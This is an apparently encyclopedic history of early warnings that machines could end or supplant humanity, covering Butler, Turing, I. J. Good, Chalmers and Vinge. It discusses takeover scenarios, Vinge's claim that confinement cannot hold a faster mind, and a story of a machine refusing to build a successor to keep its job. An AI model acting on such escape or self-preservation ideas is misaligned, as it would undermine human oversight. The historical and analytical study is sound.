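# Early warnings that machines could end or supplant humanity, from Samuel Butler to Bill Joy

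## Samuel Butler's 1863 letter on machines as humanity's successors

AI existential risk is the hypothesis that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The second case includes futures in which people survive but can never regain that potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its name in a 2002 paper. Others had described versions of the worry before then, though they disagreed about what would happen to people: Samuel Butler in a colonial newspaper in 1863, the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge in 1993, and the computer scientist Bill Joy in 2000.

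Much of the disagreement depends on the difference between extinction and supplanting. Butler predicted supplanting, in which machines take over humanity's dominant place on Earth, whether or not people survive. Either can happen without the other. An engineered disease could kill everyone and leave no successor, and machines could run the world with people still living comfortably in it, much as dogs live among people now. Whether supplanting of that kind counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much people have lost and whether they could ever get it back.

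### The argument of the letter

Butler (1835–1902) was an English writer who lived in New Zealand from 1859 to 1864, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Butler, Samuel*. While keeping sheep in the back country of Canterbury province, he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published the year he arrived. Darwin's central idea was natural selection. Living things produce more young than can survive, the young differ slightly, and those whose differences help them are more likely to live, breed and pass the differences on. Over enough generations, this produces new species. Butler explained the theory in a dialogue for *The Press* of Christchurch in December 1862. Darwin came across a copy and recommended it to an editor for giving "so clear and accurate a view" of his theory. R. A. Streatfeild later reprinted the dialogue in his edition of Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

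On 13 June 1863, *The Press* printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler compared the lever, which he considered the ancestor of all machinery, with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship. He argued that machines had advanced from one to the other in a few ages, while animals and plants had changed far more slowly. He asked where this was heading and proposed treating machines as a new kingdom of life. In his account, vegetable life had developed from the mineral world, animal life had followed, and now a mechanical kingdom had emerged, though people had seen only its earliest prototypes.

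Butler wrote that "subservience to the use of man" plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. People keep and copy the machines that serve them and abandon the others. His main example was the watch, which descends from the cumbrous clocks of the thirteenth century and is much smaller but no worse. He compared this to the way some of the lowest vertebrates once grew far larger than their better-organised living relatives. He thought watches might one day replace clocks and leave them as extinct as the early saurians. In a footnote he gave the little knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe as an example of a vestigial organ. In older pipes it had been a broad, flat foot that kept the heat off the table.

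Butler then asked who would succeed man in "the supremacy of the earth", and answered that people were creating their own successors. Every day they added to the power of machines, and by all sorts of contrivances they were supplying a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would be to machines what intellect had been to humans. He gave no example. The governor, which slows a steam engine when it runs too fast, was a familiar device at the time, but it is very far from intellect. Butler's only explanation of how machines would develop that far was the passage of time, "the course of ages". He also predicted that machines would surpass people in character, having no envy, avarice or guilty conscience, and that people would look up to them.

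Taylor and Dorin, in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, trace the idea that machines might reproduce to the mid-1600s. *Animals and Machines* includes a 1683 remark by the French academic Bernard Le Bovier de Fontenelle, who teased those who believed animals were machines by observing that a male and a female dog-machine, left side by side, eventually produce a third. *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* has since added John A. Etzler and others to this early history. Benjamin Disraeli marvelled at "machines making machines" in his novel *Coningsby* (1844). Butler's contribution was to apply Darwin's ideas to machines. His letter is the earliest work on machines that both reproduce and evolve that Taylor and Dorin (2018) discuss in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, though they searched mainly in English.

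### Domestication and the condition attached to it

Butler expected humanity to survive under the machines. Man will become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", he wrote, and will probably be better off tame than wild. He reasoned that machines would look after people because they would need them to breed, feed and repair machines and turn their remains into new ones. He compared this to people's dependence on animals. If every animal in Great Britain except man died and all foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful, and he thought machines would fare as badly or worse without mankind.

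This reassurance holds only while machines cannot reproduce without help, and Butler contradicted himself on that point within a paragraph. He first wrote that the breeding of machines would "remain always in our hands". A few lines later, he wrote that machines would depend on people only until they developed reproductive organs of a kind hardly yet conceivable. He allowed that this might happen, because man's interest lay in that direction and machinery was already making machinery. He did not say what the machines would do with people they no longer needed.

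Butler also set no date, so the passage of time alone cannot prove him wrong. Taylor and Dorin noted in 2018 that nobody had yet built the large self-reproducing machines that early writers imagined, although computer viruses do copy themselves. In December 2026, machines still rely on people for their ore, their power stations and most of their repairs, and to that extent his condition still holds.

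Later readers have tended to make the letter grimmer than it is. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) opens a timeline of ideas about AI risk with the letter and files it under "existential risk to humanity". That label is defensible if permanent domestication counts as a drastic loss of potential, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean extinction. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* describes the successors as "hostile creatures", which is wrong because Butler's machines are serene and he expected them to be kind. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was more accurate when he posted the letter in January 2025. TechSpot reported that he presented it as proof that the question of pausing or stopping AI is more than 161 years old.

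### The closing dilemma

After promising his readers a comfortable captivity, Butler abruptly ended the letter by demanding "war to the death" against the machines. He wanted people to destroy every machine and return to humanity's primeval condition. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he argued, the objection would prove that the harm was already done, that servitude had begun, and that people had accepted it.

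Butler's argument is not quite conclusive. Someone might refuse to destroy the machines because they are worth having, without conceding that people have lost the power to choose. People could also destroy some machines and keep others, as a whole nation does in Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Nor does dependence amount to servitude. A farming country cannot give up wheat without mass starvation, but wheat does not govern it. Finally, if people would be happier tame, the case for war must rest on the worth of being one's own master rather than on human welfare. Butler never argued for that worth, but assumed his readers would feel it.

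### How far the analogy with evolution holds

Much of the analogy is sound. Designs do descend from earlier designs with modifications, useful variants spread, and old features linger after they have lost their purpose. But under natural selection nobody chooses which traits spread; a trait spreads because its bearers leave more offspring, whether or not anyone benefits. Machines multiply when people decide to build more of them, which is much closer to breeding sheep, and centuries of breeding have not brought sheep any nearer to supremacy. Selection for usefulness to people ought, on the face of it, to produce machines that are useful to people. Butler's footnote contrasts "human selection", which is prompt and makes mistakes, with natural selection, which is slower and surer, but he did not ask how this difference affected his conclusion.

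The argument is stronger if the machines reproduce with variations of their own. Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, described this case to a Cambridge debating society in about 1867. According to Taylor and Dorin, Marshall imagined a learning machine that might make others like itself. The copies would differ slightly by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings would get fuel most easily and run longest. Natural selection would then operate without anyone choosing which machines survived.

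The argument also becomes stronger if the people who choose are less free than they seem. Each manufacturer may buy the machine that is profitable, and competitors may have to follow, though nobody chooses the overall result. Butler only hints at this in the 1863 letter, when he remarks that man's interest lies in making machines more fertile. He developed the point nine years later, after exploring a different view of machines.

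### Machines as limbs, machines as parasites

In July 1865 Butler published arguments on both sides of the question. On 1 July the *Reasoner*, a London paper, printed "The Mechanical Creation", an enlarged version of the letter. On 29 July *The Press* printed "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly "drunken night-work"), in which he called it a mistake to "animalise" machines and to expect them to triumph over mankind. He attributed the mistake to "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself.

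On this second view, machines are limbs that people make for themselves and use outside their bodies. The first ape to pick up a stick lengthened its arm. A pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory, and a railway train is a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people may own at once. The new limbs also change their owners, because the tools and institutions people are born into help make them what they are. If this is right, machines cannot supplant humanity, because they are part of it.

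Power can still become concentrated among a few people. Butler wrote that a man rich enough to command the strength of a thousand horses is a more highly organised being than a man with the strength of one, though not a better one. He added that he would hardly like to commit himself to the idea. His subject had shifted from the contest between people and machines to the difference between people who own many machines and people who own few.

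*Erewhon* returns to the first view and makes it more pessimistic. Three chapters called "The Book of the Machines" present the argument as an Erewhonian treatise, and Alan Turing invoked them in 1951. In the letter, people's role in breeding machines guaranteed people good treatment, but the treatise removes that guarantee. As Taylor and Dorin explain, Butler now treated reproduction as the work of a whole population of machines, comparing a complicated machine to "a city or society", and he drew on the way bees pollinate flowers. A plant that needs bees still reproduces, and if people play the bees' part for machines, that role gives them no control over the process.

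The treatise also explains why people keep improving machines. They have what Butler called a "grovelling preference" for material gain over the life of the spirit. Every improvement brings its buyers some gain, so human choice drives the machines' advance when it ought to have kept them subordinate. This time, people do not improve in captivity. Taylor and Dorin report that machines might even out the differences between strong and weak so much that the human race would degenerate and the body become "purely rudimentary", like the knob on the pipe.

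### Whether Butler meant it

Some reviewers of *Erewhon* thought these chapters mocked Darwin, and Butler wrote to Darwin to correct them. In the letter, which the Darwin Correspondence Project catalogues as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called the theory that machines are about to supplant the human race "obviously absurd". He had first developed it "for mere fun" and "without a particle of serious meaning", then put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler defended Christian belief by comparing it to the course of nature. He had kept this quiet partly because the novel was already heterodox enough.

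A month later, Butler repeated the explanation publicly in the preface to the second edition. He called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" but declined to name the book he had aimed them at. His 1901 preface contains no such disclaimer. In it he traced the novel back to the 1863 letter and wrote that the other view of machines, as limbs, had led him to his theory of heredity in *Life and Habit* (1877), a theory he still believed "to be quite sound".

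His denial deserves weight, but he had a motive for it, since he was anxious not to offend Darwin. He also rewrote the argument twice after 1863, which suggests it had some serious meaning for him. He later recalled starting from the question of why, if living bodies are only very complicated machines, a machine should not become complicated enough to be alive. Still, the original letter is plainly comic. In it, people long for "a fertile union between two steam engines", and Butler claims that meat-eating has made livestock happier. Most probably he was playing with a question that interested him and did not believe the answer he printed. It would be wrong to cite him as a man who feared machines. The quality of his reasoning is a separate matter, and he himself identified the analogy as its weak point.

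### The comparison with gradual disempowerment

In Butler's letter, machines gain ground day by day, without a revolt, while people go about their business. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a similarly slow process in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper published in January 2025. They argue that humanity could lose control of its future without a sudden takeover. Economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed human work and participation to run. As AI systems replace people in one role after another, those institutions come under less pressure to look after people, and the loss of control could become irreversible.

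Butler saw more and more men tending machines and drew some comfort from it, because he thought a master who needs attendants will treat them well. Kulveit and colleagues fear a world that no longer needs those attendants. Their argument suggests an answer to the question Butler left open: people could fare badly without meeting any hostility, because the institutions around them had lost the reason to keep them well.

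## From Turing to I. J. Good and the intelligence explosion

Butler's machines improved because people kept copying the better ones. By the mid-twentieth century, several mathematicians were asking what would happen once machines could think for themselves. One of them, I. J. Good, considered the consequences of machines being able to design other machines.

Alan Turing had set out the principles of the general-purpose computer before the war. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, by the computer scientist Yorick Wilks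 (2019), quotes another of Turing's remarks from 1951, about keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing thought that people would feel greatly humbled as a species even then. He did not mention machines designing their own successors in either remark.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried more about speed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that a fast machine may finish acting before people know enough to stop it, so they must check beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want.

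### Good's argument

Good, a statistician, had worked with Turing on German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the war. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that they discussed intelligent machines there and that Good beat Turing at chess.

Good (1959) set out the central idea in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. He imagined a machine, costing perhaps 100 million dollars, that could design a better one. At that point an "explosion" would occur, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. The result would be either a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he wrote, would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.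 He expected little warning, because he guessed that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was near a critical size. He therefore valued work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, though some catalogues date it to 1966) began with a bolder claim: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good did little to defend it. He wrote that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve the problems that "microbes and men" had created. Barrat takes those problems to include the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, which is a reasonable guess for a paper from the early 1960s.

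Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. This would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. After the first ultraintelligent machine, people would never have to invent anything again, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

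Barrat complains that writers almost always leave out this proviso. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, ends his quotation just before it, although he discusses control at length elsewhere. Omitting the proviso makes Good's conditional claim look unconditional. The condition is also harder to meet than it looks. A machine docile enough to give honest advice about its own control is already largely under control, and a less docile machine could give bad advice that nobody is clever enough to detect. A docile machine's advice might help people control later machines, but they would need some other way to make the first one safe. Vinge later objected that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool at all.

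Good was undecided about what would happen to people. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might instead become "redundant". He did not say whether a redundant human race would live on in comfort or die out. He also asked whether a machine could feel pain, and whether people should dismantle one when it became obsolete.

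The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could make it ultraintelligent at double the cost. He offered no evidence for that figure, but his argument holds as long as putting more resources into building a machine makes it more intelligent. Having children does not work this way, since doubling what parents spend does not double a child's intelligence.

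Much of the paper concerns memory and meaning in the brain, because Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Millions of units would work in parallel, and the connections between them would grow stronger or weaker with experience. Its teachers would use positive and negative reinforcement, much as with a child, and it would need great skill with ordinary language. The description closely fits the leading AI systems of 2026, except for the tiny radio transmitters he imagined linking the artificial neurons, an idea that came to nothing.

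His predicted dates were much less accurate. In 1959 he had guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, or about 13 to 30 years. In his 1965 paper he judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. As of December 2026, no one has built a machine that far surpasses the best people at every intellectual activity. His 1965 forecast was at least a quarter of a century too early, though a forecast made at slightly better than even odds can fail without having been foolish.

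### Testing the word "unquestionably"

By definition, an ultraintelligent machine would be better than any one person at designing machines. But the explosion depends on how much each redesign adds and how long each takes, which the definition doesn't specify.

If each redesign makes the machine 10% more capable than the one before, it is about 2.6 times as capable after ten redesigns as at the start, and its capability can grow without limit. If each gain is instead half the last (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but capability levels off at about 1.21 times the starting level.

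If the first redesign takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many redesigns fit into 24 months.

| Redesigns completed | Capability if each adds 10% | Capability if each gain is half the last | Months elapsed if each takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 18 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 23.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 23.98 |
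| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | just under 24 |

With steady gains and shrinking waits, capability passes every finite level before the end of the second year. If the gains halve each time instead, capability levels off at about 1.21 times its starting level, however fast the redesigns come. If each redesign adds 10% but always takes a year, capability still grows without limit, but it takes about 24 years to increase tenfold, which few people would call an explosion.

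Shrinking gains do not always lead to a ceiling. If the second gain is half the first, the third is a third of the first, the fourth is a quarter, and so on, capability grows without limit, but doubling it takes more than 600 redesigns.

Chalmers acknowledges that no physical process runs to infinity, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are near the physical limits. He also concedes that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence. If it succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one, so the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean when they call one mind far more intelligent than another. There is no agreed scale for checking a figure like 10%.

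Good's argument has another gap. He compared his machine with individuals ("any man however clever"), but an individual does not build a computer alone. If thousands of engineers, drawing on decades of earlier work, produce the first ultraintelligent machine, it could outthink each of them and still do less than all of them together. One answer is that its owners could run many copies. Chalmers notes that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff considered such a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers in 1985. This answer is good if copies are cheap, but it is less convincing in Good's paper, where the first machine is enormously expensive.

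### Chalmers's premises and diminishing returns

Chalmers divided the argument into three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that this will lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that AI+ will lead to AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

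He also qualified every premise with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war, a ban or unwillingness, that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

The second premise is a more careful version of the reply to Bowden. Chalmers argues that it holds if people produce AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He thought machine learning would probably qualify. Ordinary reproduction does not obviously qualify, and neither does copying a human brain in software, because making the copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent.

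The third premise depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He illustrates how this might fail with a series of increases that halves from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Returns might diminish in this way because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and each later one may require more intelligence than the last one added.

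Chalmers replied that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to many breakthroughs, making the next increase well over 10%. He argued that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet it enabled Turing to design a computer when an average person would design nothing important. He added that even if returns diminished, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

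The comparison with Turing suggests that a small difference in ability can have a large effect once, but an intelligence explosion needs that effect to recur in every generation, even when the problems are much harder. Turing also had teachers, colleagues and a large body of mathematics to draw on. The point about speed is safer because it does not depend on the proportionality thesis. A machine that thought no better than a good engineer, but did a year's thinking in a week, would speed up engineering, at least until it had to wait for a factory or an experiment.

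Even a real explosion might be narrow. Chalmers noted that programming ability could keep improving itself without improving the ability to solve social problems or make peace. He thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, since people might refuse to build such machines, or the machines might refuse to build successors. Good had read a science fiction story about the second possibility, in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good answered that the machine could gradually improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. That might satisfy a machine worried about losing its job, but not one that expected its improved self to want different things.

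### AI research led by AI in 2026

By 2026 the feedback that Good described had partly begun. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

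In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluator METR examined AI progress using data from OpenAI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

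These figures make it hard to argue that AI research has already run into steeply diminishing returns, but they do not establish the proportionality thesis. Claude's share of the work could rise without the work going proportionately faster, and a faster fall in loss does not show how much of the improvement came from AI researchers rather than from human ideas or additional computing power. Loss also measures prediction, and only indirectly measures the ability to design a better model.

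In Good's paper, ultraintelligence comes first and sets off the explosion, but AI now contributes to its own improvement while falling short of his definition. Chalmers had allowed for this, writing that a system far below human level overall could start the same process if it could improve itself or design better systems, although it was not obvious to him that any such system would exist. In 1959 Good expected a very short transition, with no really useful machine until the last moment, which has turned out to be wrong. His 1965 suggestion that people and machines working closely together would perform the best intellectual feats in the meantime has held up better.

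### Good's changes of mind

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) again expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He emphasised its promise and its dangers, and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers.

Twelve years later he was more hopeful. In "Ethical machines" (1982), he proposed that a machine could infer ethics from human examples, and called this "one reason for not fearing it". The proposal offers what the 1965 proviso lacked, a way for a machine to learn how to behave without anyone writing down all the rules. But a machine could understand what people consider right without wanting to do it, just as a confidence trickster can understand honesty.

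Good's last known view was much darker. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked for a biography. According to Barrat, Good wrote one in the third person and quoted the opening sentence of his 1965 paper as his words "during the Cold War". He now suspected that "survival" in that sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings."

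This reasoning is more about governments than machines. Every country might prefer that nobody build an ultraintelligent machine, yet each might build one for fear that another would do so first. Chalmers heard the same reasoning when he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. Their consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent such AI, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power created it first.

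The evidence that Good changed his mind in this way is thin. It consists of a few sentences in one biographical note, which nobody read aloud at the ceremony and which is known through Barrat. Barrat got his copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant. She had already told him that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but she may have been remembering the note. Barrat calls the note playful. In it, Good wrote only that he "suspects", gave international competition as his whole argument, and treated machines taking over and human extinction as interchangeable.

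Barrat also overstates the change by calling it a U-turn. Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, and in 1965 he was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. If the note is a fair record of what he thought at 82, he had stopped believing that people could still influence the outcome.

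## Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the end of the human era

I. J. Good was unsure what would become of people after an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, thought nobody could know. He called the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to humans "the Singularity".

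### Where the idea came from

*John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article for the mathematician and computer pioneer, had used the word earlier. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend, about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The phrase comes from mathematics, where a function near an essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to every value. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, without making clear which of them chose the word or mentioning intelligent machines.

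Vinge first used the term on a panel in 1982, as he recalled in a 2001 interview quoted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*. He thought von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing", because Vinge's own singularity would come from technology creating something smarter than humans. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls a column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the column he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. He also complained that it was ruining science fiction, because anyone who wanted to write an intelligible story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress.

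Vinge presented the full argument ten years later, at a symposium at NASA's Lewis Research Center on 30 and 31 March 1993. According to NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the organisers wanted to encourage thinking about the science needed to explore and develop space over the next thousand years. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. "Shortly after," he added, "the human era will be ended." He published a slightly revised version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), in that winter's *Whole Earth Review*.

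### Faster progress and an unknowable future

Vinge saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network might wake up, together with its users, as a single entity. The link between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. He took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but the first three, as he acknowledged, depend largely on better computer hardware, so a failure to improve hardware would hold back all three.

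Vinge expected progress to speed up by analogy with the rise of humans. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because a species tests a new trait by living or dying with it. People can imagine the results of an idea and reject the bad ones, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran the same kind of simulation at far higher speed would outpace people, and they could use that speed to create still more intelligent machines. The analogy makes a great acceleration believable, but it does not show how large it would be, because a simulation is limited by the knowledge that goes into it. Engineers still build prototypes because their models leave things out.

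Vinge also reasoned that if minds greater than ours drive events, people cannot foresee where events will go. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) said that what lies beyond the Singularity is as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". That is too strong. A weak chess player who cannot predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict who will win, and people may likewise be able to say something about a superior mind without following its thoughts. A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, replies collected by the economist Robin Hanson, argued that those who passed beyond the human horizon would still face the laws of physics and would still have to deal with everyone else to command physical power. Vinge himself ventured several predictions about the world after the Singularity, including networks that let minds communicate far faster than speech.

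Vinge credited Good with capturing "the essence of the runaway" but thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. A machine more intelligent than people, Vinge wrote, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison leaves out that people, unlike rabbits, will design at least the first of their superiors and can try to choose their aims, so superior intelligence alone does not determine whose purposes a machine serves. Vinge argued, however, that competition would leave designers little room to choose well.

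### Why he thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that forbids such an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first.

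Von Neumann had doubted the value of bans for a different reason. In a 1955 passage included in organism.earth's *All quotes from John von Neumann*, he wrote that technologies and their underlying sciences are so intertwined that suppressing one dangerous kind of technology would, in the long run, require ending all technological progress. Unlike Vinge's argument, which depends on rivalry, his would apply even under a single world government.

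Rivalry makes a ban by one country self-defeating, but a verifiable ban that every country kept would give none of them an advantage. Vinge assumed without argument that no such agreement would hold. He also did not address the fact that a machine nobody can control gives its owner no lasting advantage, so a government that believed his warning would have less reason to race. It would still have some reason if it thought that it could control the machine or that a rival would build one anyway.

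Vinge also saw a problem with safety rules like those the novelist Isaac Asimov imagined for robots. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and human competition would then favour the dangerous version. He did not believe physical confinement would work either, because a mind much faster than its keepers would find a way round it. Still, he found Asimov's dream of a willing servant attractive. With a thousand times its owner's abilities, such a servant could grant every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left over.

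Vinge's claim that safety would reduce a machine's ability that much is a factual one, but he supported it only with conjecture. Some restrictions make a product more useful, as brakes do for a car, and buyers would pay for those. His argument is stronger when the danger falls on people other than the buyer, because the buyer then has no reason to pay for protection.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

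Much speculation about superintelligence concerned machines that think like people, only faster, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". A mind running a million times faster than a human one would live through about 2,700 years in a single day of outside time. He guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. By then it would have lived for tens of thousands of years, and elsewhere in the essay he estimated that any mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after only a few thousand years.

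Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean intelligence that differs from ours in kind. He could not say precisely what it would be like, so he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He plainly thought it would not. A strongly superhuman mind would be to ours as ours is to a dog's, and more time would not let us catch up.

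Weak superhumanity is enough to speed up research and to alarm anyone trying to supervise it. Vinge's claim that the future is unknowable depends mostly on the strong kind, because a person given enough years could presumably follow anything worked out by a human mind that was merely faster.

### Extinction and the comparison with animals

Vinge wrote that the era after humanity could be "pretty bad". He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility and suggested that it might not be the scariest. Butler had found it comforting to compare people's future to the life of a horse or a dog, but Vinge considered all the ways people treat animals and found no comfort in the comparison.

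Vinge's worst case concerned new minds more than surviving people. Advanced machines would still have plenty of jobs that needed roughly human intelligence, inside small devices or as minor parts of larger minds. Some of the minds doing those jobs might only process signals, while others might be very like humans, but with a single-minded dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993. None would have to be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing to humanity left. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told computing specialists that unpleasant work for creatures of about human intelligence would very likely remain.

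Vinge became less worried about extermination, though not about how quickly machines could advance. According to the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), a summary of a talk he gave in San Francisco, he thought AIs would be wise enough to keep people as a backup, since people can function without massive connectivity. Asked how long machines might be clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them, he replied, "About four hours." He may have been joking, but the reassurance is weak either way because, like Butler's in 1863, it lasts only as long as the machines need people.

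### The Meta-Golden Rule and intelligence amplification

One of Vinge's hopes came from Good, whose "Meta-Golden Rule" he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge attributed the rule to Good from memory; he remembered hearing it in the 1960s but could not find the source. He admitted that its payoff was hard to spell out, and most of his friends did not believe in it. People who treat their equals well can expect some return, but a rabbit has nothing to offer a person who spares it. The rule makes practical sense for a machine that expects to meet a still greater mind that will care how the machine treated its inferiors.

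Vinge gave more attention to intelligence amplification, which means making people more capable with computers, networks and direct links to the brain. He thought it would probably be an easier way to reach superhumanity than AI alone, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. Developers were also already working on it, often without realizing it. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

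Vinge proposed computer access that did not tie people to one spot, better software for group work, and tools that let artists and machines work together. He thought a brain link carrying only 100 bits a second would help stroke victims who otherwise had to communicate through menus. He also suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop while connected to simulated neural structures.

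Vinge also suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. The world champion Garry Kasparov played a match in that style in 1998, and for some years good teams could beat computers playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. If other kinds of work follow the same course, amplification will keep people involved for a while, but not in charge.

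Vinge had hoped that this path would be clearly safer, but he was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. Amplifying a few individuals, he wrote, would create "a rather sinister elite". He added that people have evolved over millions of years to be competitive, while a mind built from scratch might be kinder. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) suggested two partial remedies: encouraging public research, since nobody could stop secret military work, and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible.

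Vinge was troubled even by the best outcome he could hope for, in which humans became their own successors and treated those who stayed behind kindly. A mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing, and it might eventually feel little sympathy for the person it had once been. Parts of a self might also be copied and merged. He concluded that such an era was too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil". It is also hard to say whether it would count as an existential catastrophe, because people would have fulfilled humanity's potential by becoming something other than human.

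### What would have shown him wrong

Vinge wrote that the Singularity might never happen if either of two philosophical arguments against thinking machines was right. The physicist Roger Penrose held that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce, and the philosopher John Searle held that a program can manipulate symbols correctly without understanding them. Vinge conceded too much to Searle, because runaway improvement requires only that machines design better machines, which they could do without understanding anything in Searle's sense.

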